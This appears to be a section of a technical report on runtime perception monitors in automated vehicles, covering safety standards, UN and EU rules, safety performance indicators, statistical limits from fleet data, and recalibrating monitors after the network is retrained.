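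| Document | Status in October 2026 | What the manufacturer has to show | Role of monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Standard, published in 2022 | The remaining risk from functional insufficiencies is acceptable in known and unknown scenarios | One way to reduce a risk that is too high |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, published in 2024 | The AI component meets its safety requirements, with evidence on its data, training and tests | One way to limit the effects of AI errors |
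| UL 4600 | Third edition, published in 2023 | The whole vehicle is acceptably safe, in a safety case that independent assessors examine | The safety case must justify any monitor it relies on |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Technical specification, published in 2025 | The complete system is safe, with evidence from design through to validation | Part of recognising reduced performance and responding to it |

Under ISO 21448, as Borg and colleagues explain, developers analyse each risk and the conditions that trigger it. If the risk is too high, they modify the function and repeat the analysis. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found. Adding a monitor counts as a modification, so developers must analyse its missed alarms and false alarms in the same way.

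Borg and colleagues report from experience that ISO 21448 and AMLAS fit together well. ISO 21448 covers the whole system of sensors, algorithms and actuators, while AMLAS specifies the evidence for the machine-learning component.

None of the four documents sets a minimum value for d or a maximum for a, so two manufacturers could follow all of them and use monitors of very different quality. A fixed minimum for d would not solve this, because the risk also depends on the other values. Leaving out false alarms, and with m at 0.1 and f at 0.001, a monitor that catches half of the misperceptions leaves a risk of 0.000005 per hour if they occur once in 10,000 hours. A monitor that catches 99 per cent leaves four times as much risk if they occur once in 100 hours. A useful rule would have to limit the total risk and require evidence for every value used to calculate it.

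### The UN regulation

The UN vehicle forum adopted a new regulation in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation No. 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It was not yet in force in early October 2026 because countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation.

The forum also adopted a global technical regulation for countries that do not use the UN approval system. It takes effect only in countries that write it into law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposal for the regulation requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads alongside the safety case.

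Each kind of test suits different premises. Simulation can supply the hundreds of misperceptions needed to estimate d and the thousands of fallbacks needed to estimate f. On a track, engineers can check that a real car carries out the prescribed response in time. Road driving gives the best estimate of the false-alarm rate and reveals hazards missing from the analysis. None of these tests directly measures whether the monitors and perception fail together in conditions the engineers have not anticipated.

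GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft guidance on the new rules covers the structure of the safety case, the definition of the ODD and the tests that confirm the manufacturer's claims. A UN working party was still discussing a revised version at its session of 14 to 18 September 2026, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report.

The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as proof that the technology is safe. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, calls them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". This caution is justified for monitors because, although an authority can require a manufacturer to state what share of misperceptions its monitors catch, it also needs staff who can tell whether the test errors resemble those on the road.

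## What alarms on the road tell the safety case afterwards

If the car stores the flag that kept it behind the lorry, engineers can use it months later to check the assumptions in the manufacturer's safety case. Those assumptions might be that hazardous misperceptions occur once in 1,000 hours and that the monitors flag 90 per cent of them in time. Before release, engineers estimate both numbers from recordings and staged tests. After release, customers' cars soon drive farther than any test programme, in places and weather that the engineers did not choose.

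### A measurement tied to a claim

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to carry out this check with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that an SPI is a measured value with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A count of missed detections is therefore an SPI only if it has a threshold and is tied to a claim. Whether it is acceptable for a camera to miss 1 per cent of objects depends on the car's other sensors and on where it drives.

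An SPI for the overtaking example could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Measured value | Lane changes in which the monitor flags the left lane after the car has begun to pull out, per 1,000 km of automated driving |
| Claim | The car rarely loses its view of approaching traffic in the middle of a lane change |
| Rate in tests before release | 0.2 |
| Threshold that reopens the claim | 0.5 |

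One car that drives 1,000 km has an 18 per cent chance of at least one such flag even if the true rate is still 0.2 per 1,000 km, so a single flag doesn't show that the rate has risen. At that rate, a fleet that drives 100,000 km a week should produce about 20 flags a week, and would almost never produce 50 by chance. A monitor can stop one car, whereas some SPI violations become visible only in the fleet's combined data.

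*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes leading from lagging indicators. The flag rate is a leading indicator because it can rise before anyone is hurt, while collisions during lane changes are a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. The flag rate could fall because perception has improved or because the monitor no longer responds to glare, so it would make sense to investigate an unexpected fall as well as a rise. Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-SPIs, additional indicators that test the SPIs. If near-collisions during lane changes became more frequent while the flag rate stayed below 0.5, the flag rate would have failed as an early warning.

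When an SPI crosses its threshold, the manufacturer can correct the safety case or the software, but both take time. In the meantime, it can restrict the fleet through measures that Ratiu and colleagues list: lower speeds, excluded areas and, in an extreme case, grounding every car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes the method behind BMW's Level 3 system, gives the example of a team that examines every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. The team uses criteria set in advance to decide when to shut the system down in an area where unexpected incidents cluster. The paper says that BMW's system is operating within expected norms, but it gives no figures that an outsider could check.

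### Keeping the argument up to date

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the name "dynamic safety case" for this approach in their 2015 paper *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Such a case remains open to revision after release. Engineers identify what they are unsure about, monitor it in operation, analyse the data and respond, changing the argument if necessary.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that an argument was invalid to begin with if it needs an update after operation. That is too strict if the road has changed, for instance because a new kind of electric scooter has appeared. But low sun is not new, so if a claim about it fails in the first month, the claim was already wrong at release, and an approval relied on it.

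More recent work connects field data to claims automatically. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a 2024 method by Denney and Pai in which counts from operation revise the probabilities in the safety case and reveal gradual changes in risk. Their own method gives each claim three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, these are

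belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd and Heinemann's example is a network that detects traffic cones at road works. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They add some uncertainty by hand, because the test images may not represent the road well. While the car drives, the program examines ten frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The program merges this result with the claim's existing numbers. If there were failures, it also moves some belief directly to disbelief, so confidence falls at once and recovers slowly.

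Herd and Heinemann tested the method in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known, but a car on the road has no such record. The method also counts a frame without cones as a success, so hours on an open motorway would strengthen the claim that the network finds cones. It treats successive groups of frames as independent, an assumption they intend to relax. At 10 frames a second, an hour of driving would reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.0001, even if the car had passed only two sets of road works. For overtaking, it would be better to count each lane change once, and only if there was a vehicle behind to detect.

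### What a million hours without an error show

Suppose the fleet drives for T hours without a hazardous misperception. If such errors occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λT). This falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3, so with 95 per cent confidence the rate is at most 3/T. A million hours without an error therefore supports a rate below about 3 per million hours. A few errors raise the limit but do not make the data useless:

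| Hazardous misperceptions in a million hours | 95% upper limit per million hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 |

The BMW paper uses an average instead of an upper limit for the failure rate. Its example has no lane-keeping failures in 2,000 hours, from which it estimates a rate of 0.0005 per hour. The 95 per cent upper limit is three times as high. Under the paper's assumptions, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true rate exceeds the average.

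For components that act only on demand, the paper counts trials and estimates the failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). In its example, three sensor channels miss an obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 test-track runs. The formula gives about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, but the printed results are ten times smaller. If a program copied one of these printed figures into a safety case, every claim that depended on it would make the system look safer than the evidence supports.

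The limit of 3 per million hours applies only to the software that drove those hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving itself for two hours a day, needs 500 days to reach a million hours. If the manufacturer changes the perception network every month, each version collects about 60,000 hours, which supports a limit of only 50 per million hours. The manufacturer can also count hours from earlier versions if it shows that an update does not affect perception, the monitor or the planner, which is easy for a new map display but hard for a retrained network.

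The average also holds only if the mix of roads and conditions stays the same. If 5 per cent of the million hours were in low sun, those 50,000 hours support a limit of 60 per million hours for low sun. A manufacturer that starts selling the car in a country with long winter evenings cannot rely on the old average there.

Finally, "no hazardous misperception" means that nobody noticed one. If the manufacturer's checks find only half of such errors, the limit doubles to 6 per million hours.

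### Errors that leave no entry

When the detector misses a car and the monitor raises no flag, the log looks the same as it would on an empty road. A log that records only flags therefore can't reveal these misses, which are the errors that matter most.

Other triggers for recording can share this weakness. Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, propose recording sensor data only when the traffic situation matches no entry in a catalogue of known ones. One of the three entries in their example describes a car alone in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. If the detector misses a vehicle behind the car, the situation matches that entry and the car records nothing. This problem did not arise in their driving simulator test, because the simulator supplied the sensor values.

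The simplest remedy is to save recordings of randomly chosen lane changes, flagged or not, and have people review them. Suppose the safety case assumes one unflagged miss per 10,000 lane changes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher, reviewers would need to examine about 30,000 lane changes and find no unflagged misses. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. If half of the unflagged misses occur in the 5 per cent of lane changes made in low sun, the rate in low sun is ten times the overall rate, and 3,000 low-sun recordings are enough to test that.

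A larger network can search the recordings first. It doesn't have to finish within a tenth of a second, and it can use later frames. Once a motorcycle is clearly visible at 40 metres, the network can trace it back to the frames in which it was a few pixels wide and the detector missed it. The search also gives a direct estimate of the monitor's recall, the share of missed vehicles that the monitor flagged in time. If the larger network finds 50 missed vehicles and the monitor flagged 40 of them, the measured recall is 80 per cent. If the true recall were 90 per cent, a result that low would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. But if the larger network learned from the same images as the detector, it may overlook the same vehicles, and the estimate will be too high.

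Comparing sensors takes fewer resources, because the car can do it on every drive and store only object lists. Any vehicle that overtakes the car must have been behind it a few seconds earlier. If the side radar detects an overtaking vehicle that the rear camera never reported, the car can save the event even if no monitor raised an alarm. The comparison cannot find a vehicle that every sensor missed, and it works less well for vehicles that brake and never draw level.

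### One flag from the road to the next update

Suppose a motorcycle approaches in the left lane one evening with the sun behind it. The camera detector misses it, but the monitor flags the left lane, so the car stays behind the lorry.

The car continuously overwrites a short buffer of sensor data, and a flag makes it keep the previous 20 seconds and the next 10. Saxena and colleagues cite a rate of about 5 GB per second for a vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar. At that rate, the 30-second recording would take up 150 GB, and an hour would take up 18 TB. The car would therefore probably send a short summary first and upload the full recording only if the engineers asked for it.

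The engineers triage flags to decide which deserve that effort. At the rates in the earlier risk calculation, a million hours produces about 900 justified flags and 100,000 false alarms. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 8,400 hours, so the engineers need to sort them automatically. They can put this flag near the top because the radar shows an object closing in where the camera detector reports nothing. They also check whether the scene was inside the ODD and whether the error could have caused a collision.

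Next, people label the motorcycle in every frame, working backwards from the frames where it is easy to see. The engineers must then decide whether to use the recording for training or testing. The BMW paper requires separate data for validation and recommends limiting the developers' access to it. If the motorcycle appears in both the training and test data, a good test result may show only that the network has memorised this scene.

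One recording is not enough to train and test the network. In the car-park test by Aslam and colleagues, the retrained network recognised the person lying down only in a repeat of the scene it had learned from. It did not recognise a different person lying in another position on a dark road. For the motorcycle, the engineers would need many recordings of different motorcycles in low sun, with some set aside for testing.

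Training only on flagged events leaves the unflagged errors in place, so it could weaken the monitor in the way Terrosi and colleagues observed in simulation. Adding recordings from the random sample helps prevent this.

### Why the monitor needs recalibration

Retraining changes the values inside the network, and many monitors depend on those values. Suppose a monitor flags an image when a neuron's value is more than 2.58 standard deviations from its average, which happens for 1 per cent of normal images if the values follow a bell curve. If retraining widens the spread of those values by 25 per cent and the monitor keeps its old limits, it will flag 3.9 per cent of normal images. If the spread shrinks by 20 per cent instead, it will flag only 0.13 per cent and probably miss more errors. Monitors that use stored activation patterns have the same problem, since a neuron that used to respond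 to wheels may now respond to something else.

An autoencoder that takes only the image as input produces the same scores after the detector is updated, but the engineers chose its threshold for the old detector. If the new detector recognises motorcycles in low sun and the autoencoder still flags them, those alarms are now false. Conformal error bounds also need new calibration data, because they describe the old network's errors.

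The engineers therefore have to set the thresholds again and repeat the measurements of missed alarms, false alarms and delay. They also need a new baseline for the SPI, because a jump from 0.2 to 0.6 flags per 1,000 km may come from the new thresholds rather than from the road. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires manufacturers to link SPI data to the version that produced it, and to consider updating the SPIs whenever they assess a software update.

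Before release, the new network and its monitor can run in customers' cars in shadow mode, processing live sensor data without controlling the car. *MANNHEIM*, the final report of a three-year German research project (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025), includes shadow-mode checks in a seven-phase development cycle that runs from planning to monitoring. Shadow mode is well suited to comparing detections and flags, but it cannot show how traffic would respond if the new software made the car pull out, because the old software is still driving.

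The project aims for "continuous certification", with automated tests and evidence for each update, but an authority still has to accept that evidence. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects an approved system and, if so, to ask the authority whether the approval needs extending. An update that retrains the detector and recalibrates the monitor changes the evidence for several premises of the safety case at once, so it would be hard to present as minor.

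### What manufacturers must monitor and report

Several rules already require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after release. The BMW paper notes that the rules for automated lane keeping include this requirement, and that ISO 21448 describes the monitoring in detail. In the United States, NHTSA issued a standing order in 2021 that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.

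| Document | Status in October 2026 | Duty after release |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021 | Monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | Monitor vehicles in service and report to the authority |
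| NHTSA standing order | Issued in 2021, amended in 2025 | Report certain crashes |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Define SPIs, collect violations and respond to them |

The authority receives a crash report only after the monitor and the planner have failed, often with bad luck as well. Such reports, like those in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, cannot show how often alarms are missed. UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a recorder in the car, which stores events such as takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and minimal risk manoeuvres. The listed events do not include a flag that only keeps the car behind a lorry, and they cannot include a missed alarm that had no consequences.

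To judge a monitor from field data, an authority would need the hours driven with each software version in each condition, the number of flags, and, in a random sample, the share of missed vehicles that the monitor flagged in time. The last figure is the most expensive to collect, and a manufacturer has little reason to do so unless asked.
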